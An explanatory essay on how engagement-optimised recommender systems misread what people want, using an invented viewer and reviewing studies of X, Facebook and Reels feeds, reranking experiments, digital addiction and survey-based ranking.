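Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest a standard that doesn't favour either system. They use "reflective equilibrium", a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, to mean what a person would choose after carefully processing all the information available at the time. This standard is less demanding than Railton's fully informed self because it includes only facts the person could feasibly have known. It applies to the choice itself, however the person reached it. Marek meets it if he puts on a crime show without thinking and would have picked the same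 one after ten minutes of thought.

They also propose a test in which a service could give a small random group of users extra information and suggestions, then measure how many change their choices. People who had already reached their considered judgement should change less. Marek's service, for example, might tell some viewers how late they had stayed up that week and suggest stopping. The test is sensible but imperfect, because stubborn people will also ignore the suggestion and compliant people may follow it without agreeing.

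### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* gives a general name to the host's difficulty. An inversion problem arises when a designer wants to know about a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and the crew can turn those times into distances only because physicists know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, to infer preferences from clicks, a designer needs a theory of how preferences lead to clicks and has to work backwards from it.

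Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It reliably replaces staples such as milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and so had kept only a few small bags in the house. As those disappear, the pantry orders large bags, and then more of them. The manufacturer makes its money from selling pantries and earns nothing from the snacks. It promised a pantry that would learn the owner's preferences, but the one it built learns what the owner will eat.

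More data of the same kind would not fix this, since it would only improve the pantry's forecast of how many bags will vanish. Ludwig and colleagues argue that a conventional recommender treats the difference between what people choose and what they should have chosen as noise that averages out to zero. That works for accidents, such as tapping the wrong thumbnail. But Marek's errors at p = 0.8 all go in one direction, because he sometimes watches more than he wanted and never less. After a thousand evenings, the service can estimate his average session very precisely at 14 episodes, although he wanted only 10.

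Lerman adds a reason why better prediction may make the problem worse. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A system judged by its accuracy will tend to learn to predict those reactions first.

The same problem occurs in medicine, where the hidden mental state is an expert's judgement rather than a wish. Developers usually train X-ray-reading software on radiologists' past reports. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no such software that took fatigue into account, and most developers did not even record how long the radiologist had been working.

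Designers can get better at inferring what people want without a complete theory of the mind. For example, people click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, even when a better answer is further down. Researchers measured this bias by tracking where people looked on the page, and search engines could then give less weight to clicks on high-ranked results. Correcting for this one bias improved the rankings.

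### Data that would separate the cases

The service could ask Marek in a survey whether he enjoyed his evening, but few users answer surveys. His behaviour outside the session is also useful evidence, especially how often he comes back.

Marek opens the app when he expects more from it than from his alternative, and some evenings he has better things to do than others. Setting the utility formula to zero gives the most attractive alternative he would still turn down, which is v multiplied by the share of episodes he actually wants. At p = 0.8 he wants 10 of the 14 episodes, so the limit is 1.5 × 10/14, or about 1.07. In the cases where he wants every episode, it is 1.5. Suppose that the value of his alternative varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 from one evening to the next:

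| Content | Episodes per session | Evenings he visits | Episodes per evening, counting evenings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0, q = 0.9) | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Moreish (p = 0.8, q = 0.9) | 14 | 57% | 8 |
| Holds his interest (p = 0, q = 13/14) | 14 | 100% | 14 |

Both changes lengthen his sessions equally, but with the moreish content he visits less often and watches less overall. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about a population of users with different alternatives. If a service's sessions get longer while some users leave, its content has probably become more moreish.

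Other researchers have built on the idea that people return to what does them good. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents a model in which useful recommendations bring users back more often, while users who keep getting poor ones visit less and less and finally leave.

Return visits are better evidence of what people want than session length, but they are not decisive. The calculation for Marek assumes that he predicts his evenings correctly. If he wrongly believes every night that he will stop after ten episodes, he will keep coming back to a service that leaves him worse off. Habit can have the same effect. A link from a friend can also lead someone to open a video before they have used system 2 to decide whether to watch it.

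Changes to the service's design can provide further evidence. A reminder to take a break lets system 2 decide whether to continue. Marek dismisses it if he still wants to watch, and leaves if only system 1 was keeping him there. Many departures straight after a reminder therefore suggest moreish content. Autoplay gives system 2 fewer chances to decide. If a service introduces autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

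The number of thumbnails on a page also matters. If each one has a 10% chance of catching system 1, a page of five will catch it 41% of the time and a page of twenty 88% of the time. But more thumbnails also give system 2 better options, so the best number depends on the content. In the cases Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, the number that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number best for the user, though they found an exception.

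*The Inversion Problem* recommends comparing actions that take different amounts of thought. Clicking is more automatic than reading an article to the end or commenting on it, so a large gap between the clicks and the finished articles would mark the content where clicks are least trustworthy. (Anyone who has read an angry comment thread may doubt that commenting belongs on the thoughtful side.)

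Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In their model every item has some enrichment, meaning the value a person gets from it, and some temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. Both affect choices and ratings, but the model assumes that ratings depend more on enrichment. For example, give Marek's options these scores, and suppose that he puts 40% of the weight on enrichment when he chooses and 80% when he rates:

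| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Crime show | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Scrolling on his phone | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

A viewer may pick a crime show over a documentary but rate the documentary higher. A system that records both choices and ratings can start to estimate how much temptation influenced each choice.

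Marek does better if the service offers him the crime show, which gives him an enrichment of 5, than if it recommends only the documentary. In that case he would pick up his phone, which has a higher choice score than the documentary, and get an enrichment of 1. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, then saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. By the same reasoning, a service should hold back its tempting videos from a student who ought to be revising, since almost anything it shows will be worse for the student than revising.

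Anwar and colleagues found that their method beat recommenders that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Neither test showed the method's recommendations to actual viewers. The method suits film and video services better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it and so hardly choose.

### Hurried choices as training data

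If quick decisions are a worse guide to what people want, an algorithm that learns from those decisions should be a worse guide too. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* using people's tendency to favour members of their own group, which is stronger when they act without thinking.

The researchers asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a set of 42, and promised them a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The names were assigned at random, so they carried no information about the films. The researchers also varied time pressure. They told some participants that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told others that they had fifteen minutes and that this was plenty,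 and showed them a clock that counted in minutes.

Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer seemed to belong to their own group. For those in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points, against a base of about 18%. The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same people, whose choices were not in either training set. The recommender trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

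A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. Participants' preference for own-group reviewers was 0.5 points when they chose in a hurry and 0.8 points when they didn't, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even so, the recommender that learned from hurried choices moved own-group films up by 3.3 places, and the one that learned from unhurried choices moved them up by 1.9.

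Agan and colleagues explain how a recommender can show a bias that is invisible in the choices it is based on. A person's choice of film depends on many things that no dataset records. A recommender averages over similar people and films, which cancels out most of that variation. What remains may include a slight effect of the name. The recommender then sorts by those averages, so a film with a predicted chance of 18.0% goes above one with 17.9% on everyone's screen, however small the difference.

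This explains why both recommenders were biased in the second experiment, but not why the hurried one was more biased, since the hurried men were no more biased than the others. The first experiment therefore supports the claim about haste, while the second mainly supports the claim that algorithms magnify small biases. Agan (2025) has registered a larger version, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, with two groups of 1,600 white men, one of which has a one-minute time limit. The registry does not yet list any results.

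The researchers also looked for the pattern on Facebook by comparing the News Feed, which people scroll through quickly, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users in a separate survey said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post. The News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even when users said they wanted to see those posts just as much. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions. An audit in India, which looked at bias between Hindus and Muslims, found the same contrast between the two algorithms. These results fit the theory but cannot establish that haste was the cause, because, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how fast people respond to them.

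### Steering by refusing

Marek could also try to correct the system by refusing crime shows until it offers him something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In this model, system 2 now decides whether to start an item, and system 1 decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm is designed to maximise viewing time and uses each response to update its estimate of what kind of user it is serving.

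Suppose Marek values a crime show at 8 and a documentary at 10, but watches crime shows for longer. Many other users do prefer crime shows. If Marek accepts every crime show the service offers, it cannot distinguish him from those users, and his choices give it no basis for changing what it offers. He can show that his preferences differ by refusing a crime show, but then he loses the 8 he would have got from watching it.

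People usually care less about later rewards than about immediate ones. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight Marek gives to the next item relative to the current one. If he always gives in, he gets 8 every time, which is worth 8/(1−γ) to him in total. If he refuses once, and the service switches to documentaries, he gets nothing now and 10 every time afterwards, which is worth 10γ/(1−γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), which has to be longer than

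r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the reward from the better item and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. For Marek this is 10/2, or 5 items. If he looks further ahead than that, he can train the service. If he doesn't, he keeps accepting crime shows and the service gets its way. The condition applies when people with Marek's tastes are too few to sway the algorithm otherwise.

The closer the two items are in value, the longer the horizon has to be. If the crime show were worth 9.5, Marek would have to look more than 20 items ahead, but he would lose only 5% of the value of each item by giving in. I'm more worried about cases where the tempting item is much worse. Resisting it takes less foresight, but someone with hardly any will still give in and lose more.

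A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Marek can then tell the service what kind of user he is without turning down every crime show. If crime shows hold him twice as long as documentaries and the nuisance of a press counts as 1, the horizon he needs falls from 5 items to 3.5. X's "not interested" button is roughly this kind of signal, though users can't know how much difference one press will make.

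Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves, which makes steering look easier than it probably is. A person's aims can also change between sessions. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants calm music while working but in the evening wants to hear a favourite singer whose songs are too distracting for work. The model therefore treats the listener's type as uncertain at the start of each session, and the listener has to reject the singer's songs again the next morning.

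## What feeds built for engagement give their users

Steering a feed is worth the effort only if the feed gets something wrong. Marek's video service is invented, but researchers have tested real feeds on thousands of people. They have asked people about the posts they saw and changed which posts appeared in their feeds.

Critics of these feeds make three complaints that are easy to confuse: people see posts they say they don't want, they regret the time they spend, and the feed harms them, for instance by making them anxious or lonely. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone can want to see every post in their feed and still regret staying up until two in the morning to read it. Someone else may dislike half the posts they see but stop after ten minutes, unharmed.

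### Wanted and unwanted posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people want the posts they get. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, who installed a browser extension. It copied the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, covering the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order. For each post, they said whether it was political, what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown posts like it on Twitter.

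The chronological posts make the comparison fair, because people who follow angry accounts will see a lot of anger under any system. But users might also prefer the angry posts from the accounts they follow and have no way of asking for more of them. The question about what they wanted to see addresses that possibility.

The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones. Differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological posts varied.

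| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.06 would mean that users rated a random post from the algorithm's ten above a random chronological post about 52 times in 100. At −0.18, they would do so about 45 times. So users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better than chronological posts overall, but liked its political choices somewhat less. The algorithm's political posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

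Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it. By that measure users preferred the algorithm, but when asked, they had almost no preference except on politics, where they preferred the newest posts without any ranking.

The small positive figure is more respectable than it looks. The chronological posts all came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, while the algorithm could also show posts from strangers, and it still did slightly better. But the algorithm also had a vast supply of posts and a detailed record of each user, so one might have hoped for more than 52 in 100.

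Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on people's answers would have contained. They scored each post 1 for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten highest. If someone said yes to six of twenty posts, no to five and was indifferent to nine, the new feed would contain the six and four of the nine chosen at random.

This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but more one-sided. It had fewer partisan posts almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side were rarer than in the algorithm's feed, while attacks on the other side were about as common.

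On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found more racial bias in the News Feed than in users' answers about the same posts, which fits the idea that favouritism comes from acting in haste. The Twitter result doesn't fit that idea neatly, because users' answers favoured their own political side more than the engagement algorithm did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference.

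They also tried filling the leftover places with the least hostile of the posts that users were indifferent to. This greatly reduced hostility without adding more posts from the users' own side. It is a sensible way to break a tie, but users had expressed no preference among those posts, so the aim of reducing hostility was the researchers' own.

The audit has several limitations. The simulated feed had only about twenty posts to choose from, roughly half of them already picked for engagement, so polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Rating twenty posts in a row is also not much like scrolling. Participants in the news study by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, thought about the balance of a whole feed, which a question about a single post doesn't capture. A chronological feed also partly reflects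 algorithms, because people find some of the accounts they follow through them.

### Likes, reposts and angry replies

People can also judge a feed by what they value in life. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and has been tested in many cultures. A browser extension then collected each person's For You feed and recent posts from the accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

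The researchers looked only at posts from followed accounts, and estimated how the values in a post were related to its promotion into the For You feed. X tended to promote posts that expressed obedience to rules, a secure society and tradition. It tended to demote those about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. (It demoted posts about personal status and success as well, so this was not a simple preference for selfishness.)

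To compare these boosts with what each person valued, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation. It equals 1 when two rankings agree exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose Lena ranks four of the values like this:

| Value | Lena's rank | Rank by X's boost | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
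| Secure society | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tradition | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With four items, the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squares, or 1 − 12/10 = −0.2. Lena's favourite value has dropped to the bottom, and the other three have kept their order.

Across all 19 values, people's own values correlated on average at 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, so people had, on the whole, chosen accounts that suited them. But their values correlated at −0.15 with what X promoted from those same accounts. That correlation is weak, roughly a milder version of Lena's case, but a feed that served people's values should produce a positive one.

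| Rank correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What they believed X promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |

In a second round of the study, the figure was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Users from both parties thought the feed suited their values better than it did.

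Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, so an algorithm that learned only from those might have done better. Replies are different, because people reply to argue as well as to agree. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Lena will like a neighbour's post about volunteering, and a 0.5% chance that she will reply angrily to a post by a politician she can't stand. X's 2023 weights counted any reply, even an angry one, as much as 27 likes. The neighbour's post therefore scores 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the politician's scores 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.0675, so the politician's post ranks first even if both forecasts are right. If Lena does reply, the system raises its estimate that she will reply to such posts and shows her more of them.

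This explanation is plausible but has little support so far. The researchers logged 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They did not change anyone's feed or replies, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The comparison also appears to use the same boosts for everyone. If so, the figure could be negative because most people rank caring highly and X's algorithm demotes it in general, even if no user's own replies misled the system. Popular taste may also play a part, since the posts that drew the most likes and replies across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

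In the study, likes and reposts made up over nine-tenths of people's engagement and went mostly to posts that matched their values. Some accounts claim more than the study found. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, for example, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

X has also changed its formula since 2024. Under the August 2026 weights, the politician's post would score only 0.025 and rank below the neighbour's. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, conceded in response to the study that predicted replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke people into reacting). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that in July the company had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen roughly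 tenfold. That figure comes from an insider, but his account matches the researchers' on the source of the problem.

Engagement carries information about what people value, and some kinds carry much more than others. Milli and colleagues want platforms to keep using it, because so few users answer surveys or press "show less" that a system built on answers alone would know very little about most people. But they argue that answers should count for more than they do now. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the order of feeds ranked by users' chosen values and the order that engagement produced, which suggests that the ranking might change a lot.

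### Changing the feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when people use a different feed, which an audit comparing posts can't establish. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and the other 24% were using the chronological one.

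Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those switched to the algorithmic feed kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations for those who were switched. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had a smaller effect. Their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

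This modestly supports the view that people prefer the algorithm, at least judging by what they do. The support is weaker than a platform's own usage figures might suggest, because three-quarters of users being on the default is poor evidence of how many would choose it.

Researchers have since tried less crude alternatives than a chronological feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking methods on 9,386 people for about six months around the 2024 American election. Participants installed an extension that took the first few dozen posts Facebook, Reddit or X had chosen for them and altered the selection before they saw it. A control group kept the platforms' order.

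Two of the methods ranked posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another inserted news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics. Of the remaining two, one replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the other replaced them with posts that broke party stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal taking a conservative position.

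Averaged over all five ranking methods, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds a day more on X. Only the method that looked for posts with appeal to both parties reduced time on X. Reranking posts by compassion didn't, though it should have if X's own ranking were already the best possible at holding attention. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to serve society better without losing business. They don't know why X differed from the other two platforms.

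Users reported slightly worse experiences with these methods. Four survey questions asked about good and bad experiences on social media in the previous two weeks, and the combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a tiny drop but unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from the methods that added news or broke stereotypes, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064. The method that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones caused no significant drop.

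People rated their experience slightly higher when the platforms' own order was left alone, but this is weaker evidence for engagement ranking than it appears, because the five alternative methods had other aims than giving people what they wanted. Four aimed to reduce hostility between parties and the fifth to inform people, and users had not asked for content such as posts by a liberal with conservative opinions. The methods that lowered the scores also replaced or crowded out posts that users may have valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. In the project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team admits that it had barely tested the methods on users beforehand, and adds that news about the other party may simply be "kind of a downer". Answers to shorter questions inserted into the feeds each week showed no differences.

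The survey results also come from the more persistent participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that any one method led more people to drop out than the others. They could alter feeds only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing feeds on phones too might well have larger effects.

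A feed can be less extreme without being less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment, with weekly participant surveys, that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one and one that moved down toxic posts and the accounts that post the most. The third feed reduced participants' exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment. Enjoyment may not have fallen because this feed changed the mix of what people were already seeing, whereas the news and stereotype methods brought in outside material.

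### Time people wish they had back

*Digital Addiction*, a study by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song first circulated in 2021, examined whether people spend more time on their feeds than they themselves want to, which none of the experiments above measured. The economists let some participants set limits on their own future screen time, and those participants cut their use substantially. People who can stop whenever they like gain nothing from a limit, so those who set one and stick to it probably expect that they would otherwise spend longer than they want.

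The economists also paid some people to use social media less for a while. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it had been partly habit. People didn't seem to consider the habit when deciding how much to scroll, and they foresaw only some of their own lapses.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend 69 if they always acted on their longer-term preferences.

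Like the model of Marek's evenings, the estimate takes the plan, rather than the overrun, as what people want, but here there is some evidence that the plans were good ones. SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, says that people who had the payments or limits reported being less likely to lose sleep because of their phones, or to use them to put off work or distract themselves from anxiety.

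A later policy brief by the same economists, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), puts the figure at about a third. That estimate restates the earlier evidence and is not a new measurement of current feeds. Brookings' accompanying summary, *Digital addiction* (2026), says the brief recommends that policymakers consider measures to help users act on their long-run preferences.

The estimate covers social media use as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking. A notification, a group chat or a chronological feed can also keep people longer than they meant to stay. Isolating the effect of ranking would require measuring how far the 31% falls when the ranking changes. Self-control problems also do not explain the other 69% or so of use, so time spent is a biased but still useful measure of what people want.

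### Anxiety, loneliness and politics

Much of the worry about harm has been about politics. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. The results appeared in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Related experiments on Meta's platforms that limited reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

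These results are good reasons to doubt that a few months of engagement ranking makes an individual user much more partisan. They are less informative about a world without engagement ranking, because everybody else's feed stayed the same, and politicians and journalists had the same incentive to write posts that would do well under the old rules. We also can't infer from the results whether people wanted the posts they saw, since a feed can bore or annoy someone for three months without changing their political views.

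Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on polarisation on X, although switching the algorithm on shifted some opinions about policy and current events. Stray and colleagues reduced polarisation, but only slightly. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Neither of these two experiments found a significant effect on well-being. Leaving a platform seems to help a little more. In two studies of people who deactivated Facebook before American elections, Allcott and other colleagues found improvements of 0.09 standard deviations in well-being and about 0.06 in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those studies compared having Facebook with not having it, so they can't show which part of Facebook causes the harm.

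Toxic posts hold people's attention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide rude and hostile content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants, according to one researcher's ProMarket article, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). People with filtered feeds spent less time on them and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. They spent some of that time on other platforms. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, and the researchers concluded that engagement and welfare do not necessarily go together.

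Their next experiment makes it less clear in which direction the two differ. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit, and measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with standard medical questionnaires. The extension hid anything that at least a third of human raters were predicted to call toxic, which cut the toxic share of what people saw from nearly 8% to almost nothing. One control group had nothing hidden, and another had a similar number of posts hidden at random.

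After six weeks, anxiety and depression symptoms among people with cleaner feeds had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control groups, or about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. About 31% of the sample had symptoms that severe at the start. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so the increase was not just due to seeing fewer posts.

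The researchers think that removing the insults also deprived people of company. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions form around topics rather than people they know. People can learn what a cousin is angry about even from a rude post. Participants also became less likely to think they had more good qualities than other people, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

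This finding isn't settled. The effect is larger than the benefit of giving up Facebook, which is surprising for a change that most participants didn't notice. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 remained in the main analysis, although people with the filter were no more likely to drop out than the rest. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through, so that result is based on fewer people. But they found similar effects during an election campaign and outside one, and symptoms were still higher after twelve weeks. Stray and colleagues found no harm to well-being from a feed that moved toxic posts down instead of deleting them, but they also used a different questionnaire.

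If the result holds up, critics of engagement ranking can't assume that people will be better off without the content that provokes them. Platforms can't use the result to defend their ranking either, because the experiment removed toxic posts altogether and didn't test whether showing people more of them helps them.

The filter also differed from what users would have chosen. In Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, choosing posts by people's answers removed many of the attacks on their own side but kept the attacks on their opponents. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' extension hid both kinds, and most of the toxic political posts whose leaning they could identify favoured the user's own party. They suggest that platforms could instead put a warning over toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them.

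## Asking people what they want

Milli and colleagues could build a feed from people's answers because each participant rated all twenty posts. A video service can't ask Marek about every clip it might show him, but it can ask a small sample of viewers about individual clips and use their answers to predict what everyone else would say.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

The service picks viewing sessions at random and shows a short question during or after a video. Questions interrupt people, so it has to ask rarely, and most people ignore the questions they get. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the questionnaires get a click (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

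The people who do answer are rarely typical. Suppose Marek's service asks 500 heavy users and 500 light users whether they liked their last clip:

| Group | Asked | Answered | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 50 | 40 |
| Light users | 500 | 10 | 4 |

Of the 60 people who answered, 44 (73%) said yes. But heavy users were five times as likely to answer as light users. If the service counts each heavy user's answer ten times and each light user's answer fifty times, both groups have the weight they had in the original sample, and the share who said yes falls to 60%. Companies make this correction for many characteristics together, such as age, region and past activity. It works only for differences they have recorded, so 60% is still too high if the light users who didn't answer were more annoyed than those who did.

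The service then trains a model to predict the answer from what it already knows about each viewer and video, including its existing forecasts of likes and viewing time. This gives it an estimated answer for every viewer and every clip, which it can add to the ranking score. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe the rule that they and their colleagues at Meta used. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, then

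- above p = 0.76, the clip's score rises by a fixed amount α
- below p = 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p)
- in between, the score stays the same.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, Marek's feed might change like this:

| Clip | Score before | Predicted chance of a favourable answer | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Cooking | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.58 |
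| Documentary | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.60 |

The order reverses, although no adjustment is larger than 0.05. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the predictions above it were right, and the lower one so that about 60% of those below it were. They made no adjustments between the two thresholds because the predictions there were too uncertain.

Kuaishou instead trains a separate part of its network on the answers alone, because its engineers worried that the few answers would have too little influence alongside the mass of data on clicks and viewing time. This part learns from pairs of videos, one that left a viewer satisfied and one that didn't. A further step pushes the main ranking towards the same order, using a version of direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses.

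### Meta's survey model for Reels

Meta has described a system of this kind for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Every day it asks some randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It turns the answers into a simple yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Before this, the company had guessed at people's interests with rules of thumb. The new model did considerably better at predicting the answers:

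| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of confirmed matches that the system had predicted | 45.4% | 66.1% |

For these percentages to be consistent, viewers must have counted about 390 of every 1,000 videos as matches. Meta's old rules would have picked out about 370 of those 1,000 as matches, about 180 of them correctly. The survey model picks out about 410, about 260 of them correctly. Picking videos at random would give a precision of 39%, so the old rules, at 48.3%, were not much better than chance. Labeling every video a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, more often than the old rules were.

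This is a strong argument for asking people. One of the world's largest companies had enormous records of what its users do, yet more than half of the interests it identified for them were wrong. The survey model is still wrong about more than a third of the matches it predicts.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta reports that retention also improved, but gives no figure. It also found that users saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular. The higher ratings show that the model's predictions still work once they change what people see, although one would expect a model trained to predict ratings to raise them.

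### Interesting, worthwhile, or likely to bring people back

Marek could truthfully tell Meta that a crime clip matched his interests "a great deal" and still wish he had gone to bed instead. His answer about his interests doesn't show whether he is glad he watched, and a system trained on such answers may get better at finding crime clips for him at midnight.

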